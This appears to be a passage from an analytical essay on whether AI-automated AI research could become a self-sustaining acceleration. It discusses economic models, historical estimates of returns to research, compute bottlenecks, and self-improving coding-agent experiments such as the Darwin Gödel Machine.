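Improvements also differ in how hard they are to find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height. A low apple might be replacing a slow loop in the code with a faster library function. A high one might be Muon, a training method that came out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time by 21 per cent.

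Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, X the spending on agents and Y the spending on people. With a and p for how fast agents and people find apples per unit of spending, their equation is:

share of apples left = h × e^(−aX − pY) + (1 − h) × e^(−pY)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the other covers the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples (h = 0.6) and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money (a = 5, p = 0.5). Spending one unit on agents leaves about 40 per cent of the apples on the tree, and spending more on them removes almost none of the rest. Spending one unit on people leaves 61 per cent, two units leave 37 per cent and three leave 22 per cent. The agents are far ahead at first, but people overtake them after about 1.8 units.

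Cunningham and Shetty propose using this crossing point to measure an agent's ability in terms of human labour. For optimisation problems in March 2026, they put it very loosely at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Either way, the figures can't be added together across agents. If one agent is worth a week of a person's work, running it twice doesn't give two weeks' worth, because the second run looks for improvements that the first has already found.

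In the example, the best plan is to spend about half a unit on agents and everything after that on people. Each unit spent on people then removes 39 per cent of whatever is left, the same share as without the agents. The agents move the laboratory ahead once but don't change its later pace, so the gain is bounded. When a more capable agent arrives, it can reach improvements that earlier agents could not, and progress jumps again.

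The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar pattern in AI's work on a collection of problems associated with Paul Erdős. AI had helped solve about fifty, and about six hundred were left. Tao expected people to try again after the next big advance in the models and solve a few more.

The equations for a self-sustaining loop usually reduce the state of research to a single number, such as algorithmic efficiency. In the apple-picking model, however, two laboratories with the same efficiency can have very different prospects. A laboratory that reached that efficiency through human work alone may still have many easy improvements for agents to find, while most of the improvements left to a laboratory that relied on agents may be out of their reach.

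Agents can still set off a self-sustaining acceleration in this model if the apples they pick make the next generation taller. Suppose that raising an agent's reach by 10 centimetres exposes eight new apples, and that each apple adds 1.5 centimetres to the next agent's reach. That agent reaches 12 centimetres higher, the one after it a further 14.4, and the gains keep growing. If apples are sparser higher up, and 10 centimetres expose only five, the next gain is 7.5 centimetres and the gains shrink. Progress sustains itself only while there are enough improvements just above the agents' current reach.

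Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody knows how densely real improvements are distributed. They suspect that pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has relatively few low apples because testing a change takes so long. Prompting and the software around a finished model probably have more. They also assume that human discoveries don't put new apples within the agents' reach. In practice such discoveries do, so their model probably understates how long agents can keep contributing.

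### When one input can't replace another

Agents may run short of chips for experiments before they run short of ideas. How much this matters depends on whether plentiful AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. The two inputs are substitutes if it can and complements if it can't.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs with a σ above one are substitutes, and those with a σ below one are complements. With K for experiment compute and L for labour, and equal weight on both, a common formula for research effort is:

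research effort = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. If K and L both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort multiplies as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| σ = 1 (borderline) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
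| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The complements row has the same values as the two-process example, 1.8 and 2, because the equations have the same form. For substitutes, a shortage of chips slows research but never caps it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if labour and compute are complements, algorithmic efficiency can explode on fixed hardware only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which they consider implausible. They also tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at four AI companies, but two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers.

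Even when labour and compute are complements, progress can speed up a great deal before it reaches a limit. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a formula with a σ of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about 12 days. Labour and compute can also be complements when the limit is only twice today's pace, so knowing that they are complements isn't enough to tell how large the acceleration could be.

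The cap also depends on which input is scarcer at the start. If σ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with ten times as much compute relative to labour as in the table, unlimited labour multiplies its research effort by 11 instead of 2. AI researchers would help a laboratory a lot if it had idle chips and too few good ideas for using them, but only a little if it had a long queue of untested ideas.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher with one could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and study each result in more depth. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties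 of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, better algorithms don't increase the number they can run. A laboratory with ten times as much computing power for research as for its largest training run can run ten full-size experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the laboratory uses the gain to build a better model, a full-size experiment now has to use that better model, so it can still run only ten. It could run more by holding the capability of its test models constant, but the results might not carry over to more capable ones. So Eth and Davidson's reply works to the extent that small experiments are informative about large models.

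A laboratory may also be limited in how much research it can do at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The essay still argues that automated research will lead to a technological explosion, but adds that forecasts of when this will happen also need to account for how quickly technology improves the ability to use more research effort at once.

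### Algorithms that need bigger training runs

Training compute can hold back a loop in another way. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model of capability, C, in which A measures the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training:

C = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the laboratory then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400, because the better algorithms can now use more computing power.

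In such a world, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could make discovery after discovery without improving their models. Real algorithms are less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. Eth and Davidson accept a milder version of the concern, that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of computing power, and that a fixed stock of chips would offer no new scales.

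But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people or AI systems with a fixed supply of chips might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't settle this, because chips became more plentiful throughout the period it covers.

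### The months a training run takes

Some of the largest training runs take several months, and if each AI system can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, training may take up most of the loop's time. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms can also shorten the runs. Suppose a run takes 60 days and training becomes 30 times more efficient. The laboratory could use a factor of three to cut the next run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If it could do this every time, the runs would take 60, 20, 6.7 and 2.2 days, and so on, and their total would never exceed 90 days.

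*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it. In the note's spreadsheet model, retraining makes the acceleration take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasts 30.

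The run lengths above assume that research keeps accelerating, because each new run needs another 30-fold gain in efficiency by the time it starts. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that ever-shorter runs may be incompatible with a high return to research. Testing each new model also takes time, which would limit the pace however short the runs became.

### Narrow loops and practice in the real world

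A loop may keep accelerating the narrow capability that improves algorithms without accelerating broad capability, which is useful across the economy. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, both accelerate only if enough of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to broad capability.

Suppose that every 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 per cent, so the loop is accelerating. Suppose also that the same gain reduces the share of efficiency growth that carries over to broad capability by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because the easy applications come first. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by about 0.1 per cent with each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. AI would keep getting better at optimising AI, while its progress on broader tasks, such as running a hospital, slowed.

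The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. AI systems improve fastest at tasks where they can check their own work, including algorithm optimisation and much of mathematics and programming. A narrow acceleration could therefore change whole industries while barely affecting others.

Reed (2026) makes a broader argument for the same split in *The Goodhart Singularity*, claiming that automating AI research won't quickly lead to general superintelligence. He argues that AI systems become good at what they practise, not at everything together. He cites their uneven abilities as evidence, such as models that outscore law graduates on the bar exam but can't practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI. The company says an engineer there spends a week on a task that fixes one observed weakness.

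For most jobs, Reed continues, AI models have nothing to practise on. Programmers have left a huge public record of their work, but other people have mostly left descriptions of theirs. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes (Github is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of start-up funding). Training a model on such descriptions is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Algorithms that learn from less data still need some relevant data, so they don't help where none exist.

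Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap, because an isolated AI system couldn't tell whether its simulated practice was making it better at the real task. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. The problem is deeper in business, where a product's quality depends on what millions of people will choose, and those choices don't exist until someone offers them the product. So AI would have to learn most jobs by doing them, slowly and expensively, and a closed laboratory would only get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

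Reed makes an exception for coding, where an AI company can use its own work as practice. Coding is much of the work in a self-improvement loop, so his argument doesn't rule out AI accelerating AI research, though the problem he describes may limit what that research can produce.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress on narrow tasks could lead to broader abilities. A system directed only at raising benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples while in use. An AI with that ability wouldn't need a record of every job in advance, because it could learn a new one much as a person does. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because a laboratory could test how fast a model learns an unfamiliar programming language, a new game or a branch of mathematics that it had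 kept out of the training data. It is much less certain that success on these tests would carry over to negotiation or running a company, and Reed could fairly call them more benchmarks.

A Forethought article examines the related objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked for strong data bottlenecks but ended up sceptical that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. The disagreement is partly about how efficient AI can become at learning. People learn from far fewer examples than today's models do, so much more efficient learning is possible in principle. But even talented people need years of practice to become good lawyers or managers, which supports Reed's view that contact with the real world takes time.

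### A steady trend without a loop

Progress can also stay fast for years without any self-sustaining loop. A company might find twelve unrelated improvements a year, such as a faster kernel, cleaner training data or a better way to set the learning rate, none of which makes the next easier to find. If each makes training 10 per cent more efficient, together they make it about 3.1 times as efficient in a year. If the company finds twelve more the next year, efficiency rises 3.1-fold again. On a logarithmic chart this progress is a straight line, even though each gain is bounded.

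AI could supply many of these gains. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents produces a jump that soon levels off. Cunningham and Shetty still expect the total to look smooth, because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and AI makes people faster. If the agents' greater reach comes from larger training runs funded by investors, the jumps can continue even when the agents' discoveries do little to improve their successors.

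Such a trend can accelerate. If hiring more people and buying more chips lets the company find 15 improvements the next year and 18 the year after, its yearly gain rises from 3.1-fold to 4.2-fold and then 5.6-fold. On a chart this could look like a self-sustaining loop, but the acceleration would end when the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

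## Estimates of the loop's strength from historical data

To tell a self-sustaining loop from a trend that depends on hiring people and buying chips, researchers have to compare the output of AI research with its inputs. They usually estimate the return to research, r, from years when people did nearly all the research, and then separately estimate how much AI adds to research effort.

### Two growth rates

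To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency over some period by the growth rate of research effort.

The ratio equals r only if efficiency has been growing at a steady percentage rate. Suppose r is 1, and efficiency and effort have both long grown by 40 per cent a year. The field then starts to double its effort every year. In the first weeks it has hardly any more researchers than before, so efficiency still grows at 40 per cent a year. The ratio drops to about 0.5, although improvements are no harder to find. A sudden slowdown in hiring would make r look too high.

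Research effort is hard to total because it includes both people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company spending its money well gets the same amount of extra research from the last dollar spent on each input. A 1 per cent increase in an input that takes two thirds of the budget then adds two thirds of a per cent to research effort. If staff take a third of the budget and grow 2.5-fold a year, and chips take the rest and grow 3.3-fold, total effort grows about threefold a year.

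A company's total research spending, adjusted for changing prices, would give the same answer. But chip prices fall quickly while wages don't, and no standard price index covers the two combined.

### Chess engines and other software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises early estimates for software from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Their best data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each update gains. Because more thinking time also gains Elo points, the researchers could convert each update into the equivalent amount of extra computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes.

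For Stockfish, the estimate of r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the estimate is just below the threshold of one but doesn't rule out a value above it. The Stockfish tests needed computers as well as ideas, and both increased over the years. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would add ideas but not computers, so 0.83 may be too high for the software-only case.

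For each of the other four fields, the researchers knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who published relevant work. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that single observation, which leaves no way to check whether the model fits. Eth and Davidson list the central estimates for these fields.

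| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Strength of play for a given computing time | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | Efficiency of the solvers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing power needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice needed | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | Efficiency of the solvers | 3.5 |

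These estimates have wide ranges, with the 5th to 95th percentiles for computer vision running from 0.8 to 2.4. Four of the estimates are above one, but none of the four is statistically distinguishable from one. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess, where the data are best. The same kind of calculation for the whole United States economy gives an r of only about 0.25 to 0.32. Software research seems to have had far higher returns than research in general, but Epoch AI doesn't regard the data as strong evidence that software alone could set off an explosion.

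Counting authors also misses the effort behind ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers, but a count of language researchers leaves out the image-recognition researchers who developed them. The true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, and lower if it grew faster.

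### How Eth and Davidson reach their range

Eth and Davidson give the vision estimate the most weight of the five because they consider it closest to work on leading AI systems. They also cite a preliminary Epoch AI analysis that found r to be as high or higher for language models. As a rough outside check, they look at algorithms in general. Median efficiency on large problems improved by 28 per cent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 per cent a year, which would make r about 4. They warn that this figure rests on questionable assumptions.

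They then raise their estimate for two reasons. Better training algorithms combine with better fine-tuning and methods that let a model think faster, which could perhaps double r. Efficiency measures also miss some new capabilities, and including them could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4. Past gains came while computing power was growing, so they lower this to about 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

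Neither the doublings nor the halving was measured, and the final range covers almost every outcome people argue about. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and twice the effort always brings improvements twice as fast, a 32-fold gain would take 31 months if r is 0.5 and less than three months if r is 2.

These estimates were made before AI did much research. They started the debate about r but did not settle it. Most later work is about whether a return measured while the supply of chips was growing would still hold if that growth stopped.

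### Can labour replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu got their two opposite answers to this question from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, from how much more computing power per employee the companies bought as pay rose relative to the price of computing.

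In their baseline version, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes.

The other version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But the models grew so quickly that the cost of one full-size experiment rose faster than pay. In this version, companies therefore spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

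The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. They admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

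The ratio is also in doubt for OpenAI. By the estimate mentioned earlier, the company used about 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing power for final training runs, which leaves nine times as much for experiments. The two figures may be based on different divisions between research and training. The staff data also have problems, since the headcounts include people in operations and product roles, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

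The loop is hard to sustain even in the borderline case, where σ is exactly one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour therefore has a weight of one third in research effort, doubling AI labour alone raises effort by only 26 per cent. With a fixed stock of chips, r would have to exceed 3, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. Of the five fields in the table above, only SAT solvers have an estimated r above 3.

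### Progress that depended on larger training runs

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency rather than observing it directly. They usually measure how much capability rose, subtract the increase they would expect from greater training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. This method works if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally.

Better algorithms don't seem to have done so. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for pre-training became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues accept this as conclusive evidence that the usual method is wrong.

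Their extreme model of capability, min(A, T) × T, shows how wrong this measure of efficiency can be. Suppose the algorithms are already better than the chips can use, so A is larger than T, and training compute grows fourfold a year. Capability then equals T² and grows 16-fold a year. Someone who assumes that algorithms and compute multiply would divide 16 by 4 and conclude that algorithms are improving fourfold a year. If the company stopped buying chips, both capability and measured efficiency would stop rising.

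If research effort triples each year, Gundlach's figure for large runs implies an r of about 0.83, and his figure for small runs implies about 0.37. A laboratory with a large but fixed stock of chips would not necessarily be limited to the lower figure, because researchers may have neglected algorithms for small runs when they expected more chips every year. Using the small-run figure instead of the large-run one more than halves r, and most earlier estimates did not account for this difference.

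### A calibration for current models

Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers to make a very rough estimate of the whole loop's strength. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1.

For the response of capability to efficiency they use 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This figure comes from comparing models' scores on the index with the computing power used to train them. They can't yet estimate the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself.

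When r is 1, research needs twice the effort to keep up its pace after each doubling of efficiency. The same doubling improves the models by 4.5 ECI points, so the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain more than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a threshold of 15 per cent per point (a logarithmic rate, equivalent to about 17 per cent when compounded). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the upgrade had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

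To estimate how far Anthropic is from that, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the time of the earlier release, studies hadn't shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported an uplift of about four times. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so research effort doubled every 8 points, or grew about 9 per cent per point. The loop strength is then 4.5 divided by 8, or 0.56. For the loop strength to reach one over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

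Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration at present, and that the staff survey's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. Even an accurate estimate would overstate the rise in research effort, because it covers only staff output and research also needs chips. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by only about 1.6 times. The survey also appeared with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model, Opus 4.8.

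The average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first doubling of research effort took 12 of those points and the second took only the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but the loop strength would now be about 1.13, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

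The value of r is uncertain as well. The tripling of efficiency comes from an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months. Eth and Davidson give a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months for this halving time. If effort triples each year, that range alone puts r between about 0.5 and 1.5. Effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI systems accounts for 5 per cent of a company's research spending and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples, r falls to 0.86.

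The figure of 6.5 measures how capability responds to training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability responds to better algorithms in the same way, but Gundlach's findings undermine that assumption.

The following table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Loop strength | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
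| Research effort rose 2 times, not 4 | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| Research effort rose 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| Staff became 4 times as productive but count for a third of effort | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as in small runs | 0.21 | 4.8 times |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 | already above one |
| The second doubling of effort took only the last four points | 1.13 | already above one |

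The values 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. The tenfold growth in efficiency is Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of making a model, not just pre-training.

That tenfold figure fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a capability response of 6.5, models would gain about 25 ECI points a year if efficiency also grew tenfold, and about 17 if it tripled. Anthropic's models took more than a year to gain 16 points, which is much closer to the lower figure, assuming the company's training compute followed the general trend. The tenfold row is therefore probably too optimistic, unless capability responds less strongly to efficiency than assumed, which would also weaken the loop.

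### Naam's larger gap

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology has, but he sees no evidence that a sudden explosion is coming soon. He allows that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

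His gap is about three to six times the 1.8 implied by the calibration. A gap that large can easily arise. In the table, counting staff as a third of research effort is enough to bring the gap to 5.3, and an uplift of 1.4 brings it to 7.3.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that gives the same range without relying on what staff report. It estimates how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be worth as much as making each copy one ECI point better. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running models implies about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The method then multiplies this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, which indicates how much AI labour contributes to the total.

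Companies don't publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI systems. If it were 10 per cent, each ECI point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The loop strength would then be between 0.10 and 0.20, and would have to rise by a factor of 5 to 10 for the loop to sustain itself. That factor matches Naam's range, though he may have calculated it differently. On the upper estimate, the loop would sustain itself if a company spent about half its research budget on running AI systems, but on the lower one, even the whole budget would fall just short.

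This method may give too low an answer. The trade-off comes from two separate studies of old models on different tasks. The method also assumes that companies have settled on the best mix of people, experiments and AI labour. But OpenAI's share rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. A company that changes its spending so quickly probably hadn't found the best mix before, and may not have found it yet.

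The larger the gap, the more wrong the estimate would have to be for the loop to be self-sustaining already. The uncertainty in a single input, such as r, is large enough to account for a gap of 1.8, but a gap of 10 would probably require several inputs to be wrong in the same direction.

The main opposing arguments don't directly challenge Naam's number. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay by the economics writer Noah Smith on the blog that published Naam's article, presents both sides. As evidence against Naam, it cites METR's investigation of Anthropic, which attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI. It also cites Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to excellent within a few years because they could check their answers.

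Patel and Naam could both be right. AI can speed up progress for a while even with a loop strength below one. Naam's number describes how useful AI is for research now, while Patel's argument is about how useful it will become. If AI became as good at research as Patel expects, research effort would rise far more with each ECI point than it has so far.

In support of Naam's view, Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That lowers the chance of an explosion but doesn't rule one out, since a loop can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

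### What experiments could add

More years of the same data wouldn't settle the value of r, because laboratories gained staff, chips, data and better algorithms all at once over the period on record. That period includes nothing comparable to AI labour growing a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed. The equation behind r also comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

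Experiments could separate the effects of the inputs. Companies could give teams randomised budgets, as described earlier. They could also test how many improvements found in small training runs still work in much larger ones. If most do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small experiments, which would support the more optimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two versions.

Training old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data would also help. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pre-training data to give a one-time boost, but AI might be able to produce growing amounts of other kinds of training data. An r that mixes these sources is a poor guide to how long the gains could continue.

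Such tests have limits. Checking whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. The result would also apply only to current methods, and AI researchers might find methods with different needs.

The unmeasured effect of capability on research effort may be easier to test. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a difference of about 15 per cent in research output, which ordinary variation between teams could hide. If they were five points apart, the threshold would correspond to research effort 2.2 times as high, compared with about 1.5 times if the present figure of 9 per cent is right. A trial of reasonable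 size might distinguish the two if it measured the progress teams made and not just the code they wrote.

Companies already have some of the most useful evidence, so collecting it needs no experiment. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Data on the division of spending would probably help most for the least effort. It would show how much weight to give staff uplift, replace the assumed 10 per cent share in the calculation above, and improve the measure of research effort on which r depends. The next most useful figure would be the training compute of models released since 2024, since public estimates are uncertain and nobody can work out recent efficiency gains without it.

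## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

In the historical record, people did nearly all the work of improving AI systems. In an experiment, researchers can give that work to an AI system and see what it achieves. How much they can learn about self-sustaining loops from the result depends on what improved, what stayed fixed, whether the improved system carried out the next round, and whether the gains grew or shrank with each round.

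### A coding agent that rewrites its own tools

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced proof with trial and error.

Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding code that gives the model its tools and a way of working. The first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems in existing Python software, each round goes as follows:

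1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt a further 140.
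5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from practical changes, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

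Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the design changed, to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
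| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most informative about feedback. When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting the improved agents make the changes added another 11. By that comparison, feedback accounted for a little over a third of the full gain on SWE-bench and about two fifths on Polyglot. The improved agents were also better at making agents. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, against 32.5 per cent when the first agent made every change.

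The comparison isn't perfect, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the restricted version cost about $10,000. Much of the extra cost probably came from more agents working well enough to go on to the longer tests, which would make it partly a result of the improvement rather than an unfair advantage. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap there is unlikely to be luck.

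The Darwin Gödel Machine contains a feedback loop. The full system kept improving, whereas gains tapered off early when the first agent made every change. There is no sign that the loop accelerates, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gained much more. The rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive also stayed fixed.

The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the same weights in round 80 as in round 1. The agents only found better ways to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version of the system could rewrite its own training script and train a new model, but they left this out because of the computing power it would take.

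When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5 per cent and the first agent scored 19 per cent, so the improved tools were still very useful. On Polyglot, they hardly helped after the switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet from o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first agent scored 35.6 per cent and the best evolved agent scored 36.8 per cent. Changing the model raised the first agent's Polyglot score more than 80 rounds of rewriting had.

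Several successors change other parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes itself new tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, so that part of the loop is no longer fixed. But as long as such a system can't retrain its language model, its possible gains still depend on how much unused ability the model has.

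### A faster routine and a slightly shorter training run

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms rather than better agents. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system draws earlier programs from a database, uses language models to modify them, scores the results and returns the best correct programs to the database. It also keeps programs of different kinds so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.

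Later programs build on earlier ones, but the language models and the evaluator stay the same throughout a search. People also guide the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on the use of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions.

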